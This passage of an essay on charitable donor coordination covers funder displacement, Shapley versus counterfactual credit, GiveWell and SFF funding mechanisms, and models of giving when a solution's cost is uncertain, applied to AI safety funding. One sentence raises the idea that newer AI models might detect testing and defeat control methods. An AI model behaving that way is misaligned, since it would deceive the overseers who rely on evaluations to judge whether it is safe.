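Differences in donors' values make n low and also lead to the giver's dilemma. Hoffman thinks such differences are less common than donors fear, since it would be a strange coincidence if two people agreed on the best project but one's second choice seemed terrible to the other. That assumption is fair for two people who both follow GiveWell but weaker for AI safety, which attracts people for quite different reasons. Someone who funds it to protect national security may spend displaced money on missile defence. Small donors can check for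 such differences by looking at the rich donor's other grants.

Money that the rich donor never spends makes r low. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, a post on the EA Forum, models a large funder that spends a fixed fraction of its original capital each year until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and money stops being useful. If the funder spends 5% a year and AGI arrives in eight years, it will have spent 40% of its capital, so each displaced dollar is worth 40 cents on average. The post applies the model to Open Philanthropy's global health money, using forecasts of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039. It estimates that a small gift to a charity above the funder's bar is then worth about 55% of its apparent value, or about 35% if there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

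On the 55% estimate, a small donor who gives to an 8x programme that the funder would have paid for achieves about 4.4x, and would do better to fund a 6x programme that the funder has turned down. According to the post, the real effect is probably smaller than its model suggests. The model also assumes that the funder never changes its spending strategy, but a large funder can speed up a great deal, as Coefficient Giving did when it increased its 2026 allocation to GiveWell more than fivefold. The same problem is worse with pledges from Anthropic's founders, because a small donor who holds back is relying on money that nobody is obliged to give.

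The last of Budolfson and Spears's factors can turn negative when a foundation sets its budget by habit. Suppose a foundation tops up a field's funding to $10 million a year but never budgets more than it spent the year before. Small donors give $1 million once, so the foundation spends only $9 million that year. The next year the small donors give nothing, the foundation budgets $9 million, and the field is $1 million short that year and every year after. A foundation that reviewed its budget each year would notice the shortfall and restore the money.

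### Gifts that displace public money

Governments also shift their own spending when donors give, and may shift it to something the donor doesn't care about. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (Christian Jaag, 2026) models an authority that splits a fixed budget of 30 equally among two services and everything else. One donor gives 5 to the first service, and another gives 1 to the second.

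| | First service (gift of 5) | Second service (gift of 1) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gifts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the gifts, if the authority can move its money freely | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| After the gifts, if it must not cut its own spending on either service | 15 | 11 | 10 |

When the authority can move its money freely, it cuts its own spending on the first service from 10 to 7. That service grows by 2, although its donor gave 5. Without the other donor's gift, it would have grown by less than 1.7. The second service also grows by 2, twice what its donor gave.

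Forbidding the authority from cutting what it already spends fixes this for the first service, but the second drops from 12 to 11 because it no longer benefits from the larger gift. Jaag proves that in this example any rule of this kind that has an effect reduces the second service below 12, even if the rule fully protects the authority's existing spending on that service. A promise to preserve existing public spending can therefore leave some donors worse off even if the authority keeps it.

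Jaag's paper is pure theory, and it assumes that the public budget is fixed and that the authority can move money freely between services. It doesn't show how much displacement happens in practice. But a donor who offers to pay for AI testing at a public institute should ask what the government will do with its own testing money, and a promise that the gift is "additional" may not rule out displacement.

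### Who gets the credit

Donors who worry about displacement are asking what difference their own gift makes. Counterfactual credit measures this as the good that happens with the gift minus the good that would have happened without it. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes MacAskill defining the good a person does in this way. Shapley credit, which comes from game theory, is the average of what a donor adds on joining a project, taken over every order in which the donors could have joined.

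Suppose Alice and Bob are both ready to fund a project worth 10 units of good, and either could fund it alone. Removing one of them changes nothing, so each has counterfactual credit of 0. Alice adds 10 units if she arrives first and none if she arrives second, so her Shapley credit is the average of the two, which is 5. Bob's is the same. If the project instead needs both of them, removing either loses all 10 units, so each has counterfactual credit of 10. Their Shapley credits are still 5 each, because a donor adds nothing by arriving first and 10 units by arriving second. Shapley credits always sum to the total good done, while the counterfactual credits here sum to 0 in the first case and 20 in the second.

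Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that donors should try to maximise their Shapley credit. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the large project, each has counterfactual credit of 15, because the project needs both of them. If they fund the small ones, each has counterfactual credit of 10, although the total good rises from 15 to 20. Each donor's Shapley credit is 7.5 for the large project and 10 for the small ones, which correctly favours the small projects.

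However, neither donor can choose between those plans alone. If Bob has already sent his $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back, Alice can either complete it, for a total of 15 units, or fund a small project, for a total of 10. Her counterfactual credit is correctly higher if she completes the large project, but her Shapley credit is 7.5 for completing it and 10 for funding the small one. Shapley credit can also lead donors to duplicate each other's gifts. If Bob will certainly fund the 10-unit project and Alice could fund another worth 4, she gets a Shapley credit of 5 for joining Bob and 4 for funding the other project, but joining him makes the total 10 units instead of 14.

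Shapley credit also depends on how finely one divides the participants. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that get 500,000 more people in an Indian state vaccinated. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's cost is $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the cost is $2.20, even though the reminders and vaccinations are the same.

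So counterfactual credit is the right guide for a donor deciding what to do, given what others are likely to do. Shapley credit is for dividing the credit for what a group has achieved. According to the EA Forum's reference page on Shapley values, it can also prevent donors from counting the same impact twice. Sempere gives an example of displacement where both measures are useful. AMF, the mosquito net charity, spends $1 million on nets. The British government's aid department would otherwise have paid $500,000 for them, but instead spends that money on something half as valuable.

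AMF's counterfactual credit is $750,000 worth of nets, which is its own $1 million, minus the $500,000 it displaced, plus the $250,000 of good that the displaced money did elsewhere. Its Shapley credit is $875,000, and the department's is $375,000. When AMF decides whether to go ahead, only the $750,000 matters, and it should decline if its $1 million could do more good than that elsewhere. The Shapley figures are more useful afterwards, for comparing the records of AMF and the department, because they add up to the $1.25 million of good that the two achieved.

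## Ways donors coordinate to avoid over-funding

When a rich foundation and thousands of smaller donors support the same charities, somebody has to decide who pays for what. GiveWell had this problem with Good Ventures and discussed the options with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. The notes are in GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016).

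### Filling the gap, splitting it or matching

Good Ventures could wait until individuals have given, then pay whatever a charity still needs to reach its funding target. The charity would get exactly that target unless individuals alone gave more. But each extra dollar from an individual would just save Good Ventures a dollar. Ali thought donors might take a couple of years to notice this, since people in experiments also adjust slowly when the rules change. Once they noticed, some might give to less effective charities instead.

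GiveWell's policy in 2015 was splitting, which meant that the large funder paid what it considered its fair share of the funding gap and left the rest to other donors. One objection is that a funder this rich should fill the whole gap, because people go without mosquito nets if the other donors don't give.

Suppose a charity can use $10 million, and each $1 million does 8 units of good. Good Ventures has $10 million and could get 6 units per $1 million elsewhere. Individuals have $4 million and would get 3 units per $1 million elsewhere.

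| | Total good done |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures fills the gap, individuals give elsewhere | 92 |
| Good Ventures pays $6 million, individuals pay $4 million | 104 |
| Good Ventures pays $6 million, individuals give elsewhere | 84 |

Splitting does more good here as long as individuals give the charity at least $1.6 million. But this assumes that Good Ventures spends the $4 million it saves. If it never spends that money, splitting achieves at most 80 units, and Good Ventures should have filled the gap. The objection is therefore strong against a funder with more money than it will ever use, but weak if the funder has other projects nearly as good.

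Splitting resembles the 1/n rule, under which each of n donors pays 1/n of what a project needs. If everyone follows the rule, the project gets the right amount even if nobody knows what the others are doing. But donors have to know n. If ten donors all think there are eight, the project gets 25% too much, and if they think there are twelve, it gets 17% too little. GiveWell could avoid this problem by announcing Good Ventures' share first, which gave individuals a definite sum to raise. Ali had not seen splitting before, but he found it defensible, partly for this reason.

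The notes also describe a compromise. If a charity had a funding gap of $10 million, Good Ventures would pay $5 million and wait to see what individuals gave. If they gave $3 million, it would pay half of the remaining $2 million, and the charity would end up with $9 million. Each extra dollar from an individual would then raise the charity's budget by 50 cents. Another version guarantees the charity at least 80% of what it needs, so the first $3 million from individuals only saves Good Ventures money, while every dollar after that adds a full dollar to the charity's budget. A donor who can't see the running total doesn't know whether their gift will increase the charity's budget or only save Good Ventures money.

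GiveWell was less drawn to matching, where the large funder adds a dollar for each dollar that others give. Matching would make Good Ventures' giving depend on the preferences of individual donors, and a match usually covers one charity, whereas GiveWell recommends several. Economists also hadn't settled whether people respond to a match by halving their own donations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, has since adopted matching for another purpose. It wants the groups it supports to depend less on one funder. Matching pledges make up about $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Such pledges can themselves cause over-funding. If a charity can use $1 million and has a one-to-one pledge of $600,000, it must raise another $600,000 to claim the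 whole pledge, which leaves it with $200,000 more than it can use. The funder can prevent this by also capping the charity's total income.

### Giving last

Some donors give money to GiveWell and let it choose the charity. In 2014 GiveWell planned to hold these gifts until mid-February, after its accountant had closed the December books, and then allocate them without pushing any charity's funding above its target. This keeps donors who can't see each other's plans from filling the same funding gap, because the last donor to act can see everyone else's gifts.

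This disadvantages donors who gave earlier. Someone who sent $10,000 to AMF in early December might only cause GiveWell to send $10,000 of its pool to a different charity. GiveWell therefore told donors who thought a target was too low that it would raise the target by half the amount of their gift if they emailed proof of it. It had agreed to the same terms with the SCI donor.

Donors could get around the policy by giving later or keeping quiet, and one reader commented that it made him more likely to wait until after the giving season. GiveWell expected few donors to do this because it would eventually learn about the gifts and account for them in its targets. Such adjustments work for a charity that raises money every year, but would not work for a project that needs money only once.

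### Evaluators who state a curve

GiveWell's methods all need a target. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead asks its evaluators for returns curves, in a procedure it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains the steps:

1. Each evaluator states how the value of another dollar to each applicant falls as the applicant receives more.
2. Software takes the evaluators in turn and gives each one's next slice of money to the applicant where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.
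3. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.
4. The funder sets how far to defer to each evaluator, and may adjust the final grants.

Suppose one evaluator has $2 million to divide between two applicants. Applicant A's marginal value is 10 − 5a units per $1 million and B's is 6 − 2b, where a and b are the millions of dollars each has received. The evaluator gives the first $800,000 to A, because A's marginal value stays above B's starting value of 6 until then. After that, the evaluator gives B $2.50 for every $1 it gives A, which keeps their marginal values equal. When the money runs out, A has about $1.14 million and B about $0.86 million, and both marginal values are about 4.3.

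Two donors with $1 million each who knew these curves, but not each other's plans, would each give A about $857,000 and B about $143,000. A's marginal value would then be 1.4, while B's would be 5.4. Together, the donors would achieve 11.4 units of good, compared with 12.6 if they coordinated.

A funder can also use the curves to decide when to stop. With $5 million, A gets $2 million, B gets $3 million, and both marginal values are zero. If money could produce 2 units of value per $1 million elsewhere, the funder should stop at $3.6 million.

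Applicants have a reason to overstate how much they can use. If A persuades the evaluator that its marginal value falls half as fast as it really does, it gets $1.78 million instead of $1.14 million. Its true marginal value is then 1.1, while B's is 5.6. GiveWell's targets have the same weakness, but a single figure is easier to check against a budget than a whole curve.

The process equalises less neatly when there are several evaluators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group in Berkeley. The three evaluators in one track accounted for $1,561,000 of this, and the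 six in the main track accounted for the other $46,000.

One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore increase a grant, much as the most optimistic donor raises a field's total funding, but each evaluator in the S-process controls only a limited share of the money. Since 2024 the fund has also used a simulated evaluator based on the average of everyone's curves. This simulated evaluator directed about $3.6 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total.

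Grants made before a round ends are another source of excess. The fund makes early "speculation grants" so that applicants don't have to wait for months, then deducts them from the final recommendation. If the early grant turns out to be larger, the applicant keeps the difference. These differences give a rare measurement of over-funding by a funder's own later judgement:

| Round | Total expected to go out | Early money above the final recommendation |
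|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $21.29 million | $2.51 million (12%) |
| 2024 | $19.86 million | $0.85 million (4%) |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | $0.59 million (2%) |

The 2023 figure includes $1 million that Tallinn gave on his own to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the evaluators later recommended $223,000. The money wasn't necessarily wasted, because the evaluators may have recommended too little. Even the largest excess is modest, which suggests that a funder can act early without causing much over-funding if it subtracts early grants from later ones.

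The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has to account for grants from other programmes. In 2023 it shared many applicants with Lightspeed Grants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. The two programmes had separate evaluators, so the fund waited for Lightspeed's decisions and entered them in its own simulation "to avoid accidentally over-funding applicants who applied to both sources". This was easy because one donor paid for most of both programmes. Two rival foundations would first have to agree on which of them decides second, and that foundation would end up filling the gaps left by the first.

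The Survival and Flourishing Fund now publishes what it would have done with more money, for donors outside its process. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR would get $220,000 in the first simulation and $1,210,000 in the second. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get $780,000 and $950,000, so the evaluators think its marginal value drops sooner. A single donor with $5 million could copy the $5 million allocation. If three such donors copy it without telling each other, they will give SecureBio $2.34 million, about two and a half times what it would get in the $15 million simulation. The fund asks anyone who makes a significant gift to get in touch, but the published amounts can be out of date by the time the next donor reads them.

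### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract collects pledges only if they add up to a set target. In 1995 Niagara Mohawk, a power company in New York State, invited customers to pay an extra monthly fee towards a renewable energy project, and promised to return the money if too few joined. This protects donors from paying for half a project. But a donor who expects the others to refuse still gains nothing by signing.

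Alexander Tabarrok's *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998) proposes that the organiser pay a bonus to everyone who pledged if the pledges fall short of the target. Suppose a $10 million testing facility needs $1 million from each of ten donors, and each would be willing to pay up to $1.5 million for it. With a bonus of $50,000, each donor is better off pledging, no matter what the others do, because pledging is worth $500,000 if all the others pledge and $50,000 if any of them don't.

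The organiser can also close the contract at ten signatures, so the facility never gets more than its target. But the target itself may be too high. If $6 million would have been enough, the donors still pay $10 million. The organiser must also be able to pay the bonuses, and people who don't want the facility might sign for the bonus because they expect the contract to fail.

If the organiser leaves the contract open, pledges may exceed the target, and donors will want to know what happens to the surplus. Marks and Croson (1998) tested three ways of handling it in *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good*. They put people in groups of five for 25 rounds and gave each person 55 tokens a round, worth 1 cent each. If a group contributed at least 125 tokens, each member received 50 cents. If it contributed fewer, they all got their tokens back.

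Some groups lost any surplus. Others got it back in proportion to what each person had contributed. In the remaining groups, every surplus token paid 0.4 cents to each of the five members, as if a charity had spent the extra money on something else useful. Groups contributed close to 125 tokens on average under the first two rules and significantly more under the third. The groups that lost their surplus were the most likely to hit 125 exactly, and about half of their members' contributions were an equal share of 25 tokens, compared with 7% under the third rule.

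Putting a surplus to other uses therefore encouraged people to give too much for the original project, without making success more likely. Groups reached the target only slightly more than half the time under each rule. But the extra giving wasn't wasteful in this experiment, since each surplus token cost the giver 1 cent and paid the group 2 cents. MSF's tsunami surplus also did a lot of good elsewhere. An AI safety group should perhaps promise to reuse a surplus only if it has a strong second project, and otherwise return it. The experiment had just four groups under each rule, so it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

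### Paying in stages

A funder that doesn't know how much money a group can use well can pay in stages. For example, it might promise $3 million to a new research group, pay $1 million immediately, and pay the rest once the group has hired two experienced supervisors. This prevents the over-funding that happens when donors pay for growth a group can't manage.

Suppose the group has a 60% chance of finding the supervisors. If it does, the full $3 million achieves 9 units of good, and if not, it achieves nothing. Donations elsewhere achieve 2 units per $1 million. Paying everything at once yields 5.4 units on average, while paying $1 million first yields 7, because the funder can give the other $2 million elsewhere if the hiring fails.

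The condition may make failure more likely. Supervisors may not leave secure jobs for a group that has only a third of its money, or the group may hire two unsuitable people to meet the deadline. In this example, staging is still better unless it cuts the chance of success below 28%. A much smaller drop would make staging worse if the remaining $2 million had no good alternative use.

Paying later also gives a funder time to see what other donors do. Lightspeed split its 2023 grants into two payments and put $297,818 for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in the second. MATS had meanwhile received a speculation grant of $885,000, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted Lightspeed's amount as already covered. If Lightspeed had paid at the start, MATS would have received the $297,818 in addition to the speculation grant.

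### A rule for dividing fixed budgets

Computer scientists have looked for rules that coordinate donors who support different but overlapping sets of charities. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one donor who has $900 for charities A, B and C, and another who has $100 for C and D. If each donor splits their money equally, C gets $350 and D gets $50. Under the paper's rule, the first donor still gives $300 each to A, B and C, but the second gives all $100 to D. This doubles D's funding without either donor paying for a charity they don't support.

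The rule assumes that donors care only about whichever of their charities has the least money. Donors can also give the charities weights, so that one should get, say, twice as much as another. Brandt and colleagues prove that, on this assumption, there is exactly one division in which no donor would want to redirect their own gift. No other division would make one donor happier without making another less happy, and donors can't gain by lying about their preferences, even in groups. Even without a central office, the totals move towards the same proportions if donors give repeatedly, see what each charity has received and respond to it.

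The assumption matters a great deal. Earlier work cited by Brandt and colleagues treats charities as substitutes, so an extra dollar to one can make up for a dollar less to another. In that case, no rule can be efficient, keep donors from gaining by lying about their preferences, and ensure that each donor has at least one charity they approve of that receives some money.

Donors who think each charity has logarithmic returns fall between these cases. Brandt and colleagues show that these donors would settle on the same division, but that it is no longer the best they could do. If the first donor moves $9 from A to C and the second moves $1 from D to C, both donors prefer the result. Each had been giving too little to C because part of the benefit went to the other donor.

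The rule also takes donors' budgets as fixed and allocates all of the money. It can keep donors from giving too much to one charity while another has too little, but they can't use it to find out whether all four have enough.

### One pool or many funders

Donors could avoid most of these problems by giving their money to a single allocator, who would see every gift and have no other funders to compete with, but that allocator's mistakes would affect the whole field. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of rejecting a good project and a 30% chance of approving a harmful one. With three independent funders, the chance that all three reject a good project falls to 2.7%, but the chance that at least one approves a harmful project rises to 66%. Having many funders therefore makes unusual good ideas more likely to get funded, while having a single funder, or requiring two to agree, makes harmful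 projects less likely to.

A single allocator also has a lot of power. Groups it turns down have nowhere else to apply, and groups it supports may hesitate to criticise it. Adding evaluators solves only part of this problem. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, all from Tallinn, through a main round with three tracks and three themed rounds, with separate evaluators for each. Applicants normally need a speculation grant before the evaluators will consider them, and Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the people who approve those grants. So even if the evaluators disagree with each other, a group that Tallinn's circle distrusts could fail in every round.

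Donors can share information and still decide separately. If they publish their gifts and firm plans in one place, and tell each other their estimates before deciding, they often avoid filling the same funding gap twice and can average out some of their errors. But each may still wait for the others to commit. For most AI safety research, where a bad grant mainly wastes money, that problem seems worth accepting to keep several independent funders. For a campaign that could turn legislators against the whole field, it is probably worth waiting for a second funder to agree.

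## When nobody knows what a solution will cost

Donors who share all their plans can still give too much or too little in total if they don't know what the work will cost. Knowing the cost would make it easy to tell when to stop. If a solution costs exactly $10 billion, the returns curve is a single step, because money achieves nothing until the total reaches $10 billion and any dollar after that is wasted.

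Nobody has such a figure for AI safety. *Prioritising under uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) presented simple models for problems whose cost is unknown. In an essay on the same subject, Cotton-Barratt points out that people can't estimate the difficulty of building an economical fusion reactor, or of writing down a concrete description of human values, even to within a factor of ten. His model assumes that the cost is fixed but that donors don't know it and can only assign probabilities to the amounts it might be. Those probabilities are their cost distribution.

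The next dollar then matters only if it is the one that completes the solution:

value of the next dollar = value of a solution × probability that this dollar completes it

Suppose donors think the cost lies between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and is equally likely to lie in any doubling within that range. The range contains almost exactly ten doublings, so each one adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. After x billion dollars, the chance of having solved the problem is

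ln(x) / ln(1000) = ln(x) / 6.9

and the chance that the next $1 billion completes the solution is about 1/(6.9x). This is the logarithmic returns curve again, but here it comes from ignorance about a single problem.

Cotton-Barratt recommends this distribution as a convenient approximation. Nobody's real beliefs are flat across a range and zero outside it, but he thinks the error is tolerable in the middle of the range. He suggests, as a rough test, that someone truly ignorant of a problem's difficulty should give no tenfold range more than a 30% chance. The donors in this example give each of three tenfold ranges a 33% chance, so they are slightly less ignorant than his test requires.

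### Whether donors can tell that they have succeeded

If a solution is worth $1 trillion, the next dollar after $x billion of spending is worth 1000/(6.9x), or about 145/x dollars, so it falls to $1 at about $145 billion. If a dollar spent elsewhere would do $1 of good and donors can't tell whether they have succeeded, spending stops being worthwhile at that point, when the chance that they have solved the problem is 72%. A donor who requires $10 of good per dollar would stop at $14.5 billion, with a 39% chance of success.

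Now suppose donors recognise a solution as soon as they have it, and stop paying. If they have spent z billion dollars and the problem is still unsolved, they can rule out every cost below z. The remaining possibilities lie between z and 1,000, so the next dollar is worth

1000 / (z · ln(1000/z))

| Spent so far | Value of the next dollar if donors can't recognise success | Value of the next dollar if they can, and the problem is unsolved |
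|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $145 | $145 |
| $10 billion | $14.50 | $21.70 |
| $145 billion | $1.00 | $3.57 |
| $368 billion | $0.39 | $2.72 |
| $900 billion | $0.16 | $10.50 |

The last column never falls below $2.72, so continuing pays over the whole range for as long as the problem remains unsolved.

The two columns differ because donors who can't recognise success may be paying for a problem they have already solved. After they have spent $145 billion, there is a 72% chance that the problem is already solved and a 0.1% chance that the next $1 billion will solve it. Donors who can recognise success would still be paying only in the other 28% of cases, where the next $1 billion has a 0.1/0.28, or 0.36%, chance of solving the problem.

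Donors who can recognise success, and keep spending until they achieve it, also spend about $145 billion on average. But they always get the solution, while donors who can't recognise success get it 72% of the time. In this example, being able to recognise success is therefore worth about $280 billion. This suggests that donors should pay a lot for reliable ways to tell whether an AI system is safe, even if those methods don't directly make it safer.

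### Over-funding in hindsight

If donors can't recognise success, it is sensible for them to stop at $145 billion, but there is a 72% chance that less would have been enough. In those cases, they overspend by about $116 billion on average. In the other 28% of cases, $145 billion is too little and buys nothing.

The actual cost of a solution determines whether donors over-funded the problem in hindsight, but whether they made a mistake depends on what they could have known at the time. If they spend $400 billion, the last $255 billion raises the chance of success from 72% to 87%, which is worth only $147 billion. They have over-funded the problem given what they knew, even if the solution turns out to cost $390 billion and the extra money was needed.

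Suppose someone looks back in 2040 and finds that AI safety researchers had the crucial method early on, and that most later grants added nothing. This would not show that the donors were careless. To criticize them fairly, one would need to show that the probabilities they assigned to different possible costs were unreasonable, or that they ignored signs of success.

### Does AI safety have an end point?

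Some work in AI safety has a clear end, such as the result of an experiment or the passage of a bill. It is harder to say when the whole task of preventing severe harm from advanced AI would be finished. A method that keeps one generation of models under control may fail on the next, especially if the newer models can detect when someone is testing them. Even ten years without a disaster would not prove that the task was finished, because they could be due to luck.

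AI safety may also need permanent upkeep, as aviation safety does. In that case no single sum would solve it, and donors need to decide how much to spend each year. A donor could still use the model for a narrower goal, such as finding a reliable way to detect whether an AI system is deceiving its operators.

People will most likely have unreliable evidence of success. Suppose donors have spent $50 billion, so there is a 57% chance that they have solved the problem. Researchers then develop a test that passes 95% of real solutions but also 20% of false ones. If the solution passes, the chance that it is real rises to 86%, and the value of another dollar of research falls from $2.90 to $0.93. Donors who require at least $1 of value per dollar would then stop, with a one in seven chance that the problem is still unsolved.

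That calculation probably overstates the case for stopping, because it counts only the loss of the solution. If people wrongly believed the problem was solved, companies could also release systems they would otherwise have held back, and governments could drop precautions. Researchers would move to other fields, and donors who later discovered the mistake could not quickly bring them back. If donors instead failed to recognize a real solution, they would mostly waste money.

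After an apparent success, donors might therefore get the most from their next dollar by paying someone to check the result. A second test with the same error rates would reduce the chance of a false all-clear from 14% to 3% if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would help much less if both tests relied on the same theory of how AI models work.

### Other assumptions about the cost

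The $145 billion figure depends on the invented cost distribution. These are the results for some others, if a solution is still worth $1 trillion and donors can't recognise success:

| Cost distribution | Spending stops paying at | Chance of success by then |
|---|---|---|
| Any doubling from $1 billion to $1 trillion | $145 billion | 72% |
| Any doubling from $10 billion to $10 trillion | $145 billion | 39% |
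| Any doubling from $1 billion to $100 trillion | $87 billion | 39% |
| Any doubling from $100 million to $100 billion | $100 billion | 100% |
| A 50% chance that no sum is enough, otherwise as in the top row | $72 billion | 31% |

If every possible cost were ten times larger, the stopping point here would stay the same, although the chance of success would nearly halve. But the stopping point does depend on whether the probability is spread evenly over doublings or over dollars. If the cost is equally likely to be any amount from $1 billion to $1 trillion, each $1 billion adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, and every dollar in the range is worth almost exactly $1. Two donors who both think the cost is "somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion" could therefore disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars about when to stop.

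The result for recognisable success depends on the upper limit. In the example, donors are certain that $1 trillion will be enough, so as they approach it they become more confident that the next dollar will complete the solution. Cotton-Barratt also describes the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and suits people who know almost nothing about a problem except that earlier work has not solved it. Under this distribution, the chance that the next unit of money succeeds is α/z, where z is the amount already spent and α measures how easy the problem is. If each doubling of spending has a 10% chance of solving an unsolved problem, α is 0.15. Further spending is then no longer worthwhile beyond about $152 billion, even for donors who would recognise success.

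Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems will turn out to be impossible, but the Pareto distribution implies that some sum is always enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance that no sum would be enough, and the original distribution applies otherwise. Each failure then makes it more likely that the problem is impossible. Donors who can recognise success should give up once spending reaches about $366 billion, when the chance that the problem is impossible has risen to 63%. If the initial chance is 50%, they should give up at about $110 billion. If it is less than about 13%, it is worth continuing all the way to $1 trillion.

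The cost distribution can also have a spike. In one of Cotton-Barratt's cases, people know a slow, repetitive way to solve the problem but hope to find a quicker one. Suppose the slow way costs $300 billion, and there is a 60% chance that a quicker way exists, at a cost equally likely to lie in any doubling from $1 billion to $300 billion. Donors who can't recognise success and consider only the next dollar would stop at $105 billion, with a 49% chance of success. But another $195 billion would raise the chance to 100%, and that increase is worth $510 billion, so they should spend the full $300 billion.

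All these calculations assume that the cost stays the same while donors are spending, which may not be true of AI safety. They also assume that every dollar is equally useful, whoever spends it.

### Groups that don't know the target

So far, the donors have acted as one. Now suppose ten governments would each gain $100 billion from a solution, and each cares only about its own gain. If they know a solution costs $100 billion, they can each agree to pay $10 billion. No government will want to withdraw, because withdrawing would save it $10 billion but lose it $100 billion.

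The same agreement no longer holds when the cost is uncertain, as in the main example. Once the total reaches x billion dollars, the next dollar is worth only 14.5/x dollars to each government, so all of them want to stop at $14.5 billion. Together they would do better to continue to $145 billion. A government that withholds $1 billion now makes success slightly less likely instead of impossible, and the other nine governments bear most of that loss.

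*Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (Nitzan and Romano, 1990) showed that donors who know the cost of an all-or-nothing project can settle on an efficient arrangement in which nobody wants to change their own gift. When the cost is uncertain, often every stable arrangement provides too little funding. This always happens when there is enough uncertainty, and for some cost distributions it happens with hardly any.

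But uncertainty can also make people give more. *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* (McBride, 2006) found that a wider range of possible costs raises contributions if the project is valuable enough. Suppose each of five people can give one token or keep it. If everyone knows that the project needs three tokens, three people can give and the other two have no reason to. If it could need any number from one to five, with equal probability, each token has a one in five chance of making the difference. When success is worth 6 tokens to each person, giving a token returns 6/5 of a token on average, so all five people give. Nobody would give if success were worth only 3 tokens, because the average return would be 3/5 of a token.

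McBride's 2004 working paper of the same title reports an experiment with these numbers. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played about 30 rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. When the project was worth 3 tokens, people gave more if they knew the target. When it was worth 6, they gave slightly more when they didn't know it. Both differences match the theory, but they were small and at best moderately significant. In the seven sessions where the uncertainty changed halfway through, contributions moved in the predicted direction four times and in the opposite direction three times, which is hardly better than chance.

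Before each decision, the students also estimated how many others in their group would give. They were more likely to give when their estimates implied that their own token might decide the result. But given those estimates, only 65% of their choices were the ones that would have earned them the most on average.

Uncertainty had a much larger effect in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), an experiment with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten more that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group contributed too few. Before contributing, students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

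In some groups, everyone knew that they needed 150 chips. In others, a spinning wheel set the number needed, between 100 and 200, after the students had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the loss was certain to be €15 or could be anything from €10 to €20.

| What the group didn't know | Average chips contributed | Groups with any chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
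| The size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 77 | 1 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 3 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the loss would be made no significant difference, but when groups didn't know the target, all of them failed to reach it. Only four of those groups had any chance of success, and it was at most 20%. Students who didn't know the target proposed higher targets than the others, at about 166 chips, and pledged nearly as much, but most of them then gave less than they had pledged.

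Chip prices explain most of this. With a known target of 150, a student who holds back five expensive chips saves less than €5 but costs everyone in the group €15, including themselves. When the target could be anything from 100 to 200, each expensive chip reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip, and every chip also pays them €0.05, so they get €0.20 of value for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. Uncertainty can raise giving in McBride's model but ruin cooperation here because, when the project is valuable, each of McBride's five people gains more than a token's worth from each token they give.

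By this arithmetic, students should start buying expensive chips again once the range of possible targets is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether behaviour changes sharply at such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided the loss when the target lay between 135 and 165 or between 140 and 160, but 40% of groups did when it lay between 145 and 155.

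Learning more about the target partway through may also help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people in Australia $40 each and put them in groups of six for ten rounds. If a group's total contributions fell short of its target, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132.

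Groups that knew the target contributed $119 on average, and those that never learned more than the full range contributed $101. The early warning raised the average to $109 with the wider range and $124 with the narrower one. Only 30% of the groups that received no warning contributed at least $120, compared with 70% of those warned with the narrower range. With ten groups in each condition, that difference was not statistically significant. But uncertainty clearly did less damage here than in Magdeburg, perhaps because people could see after each round what the others had given.

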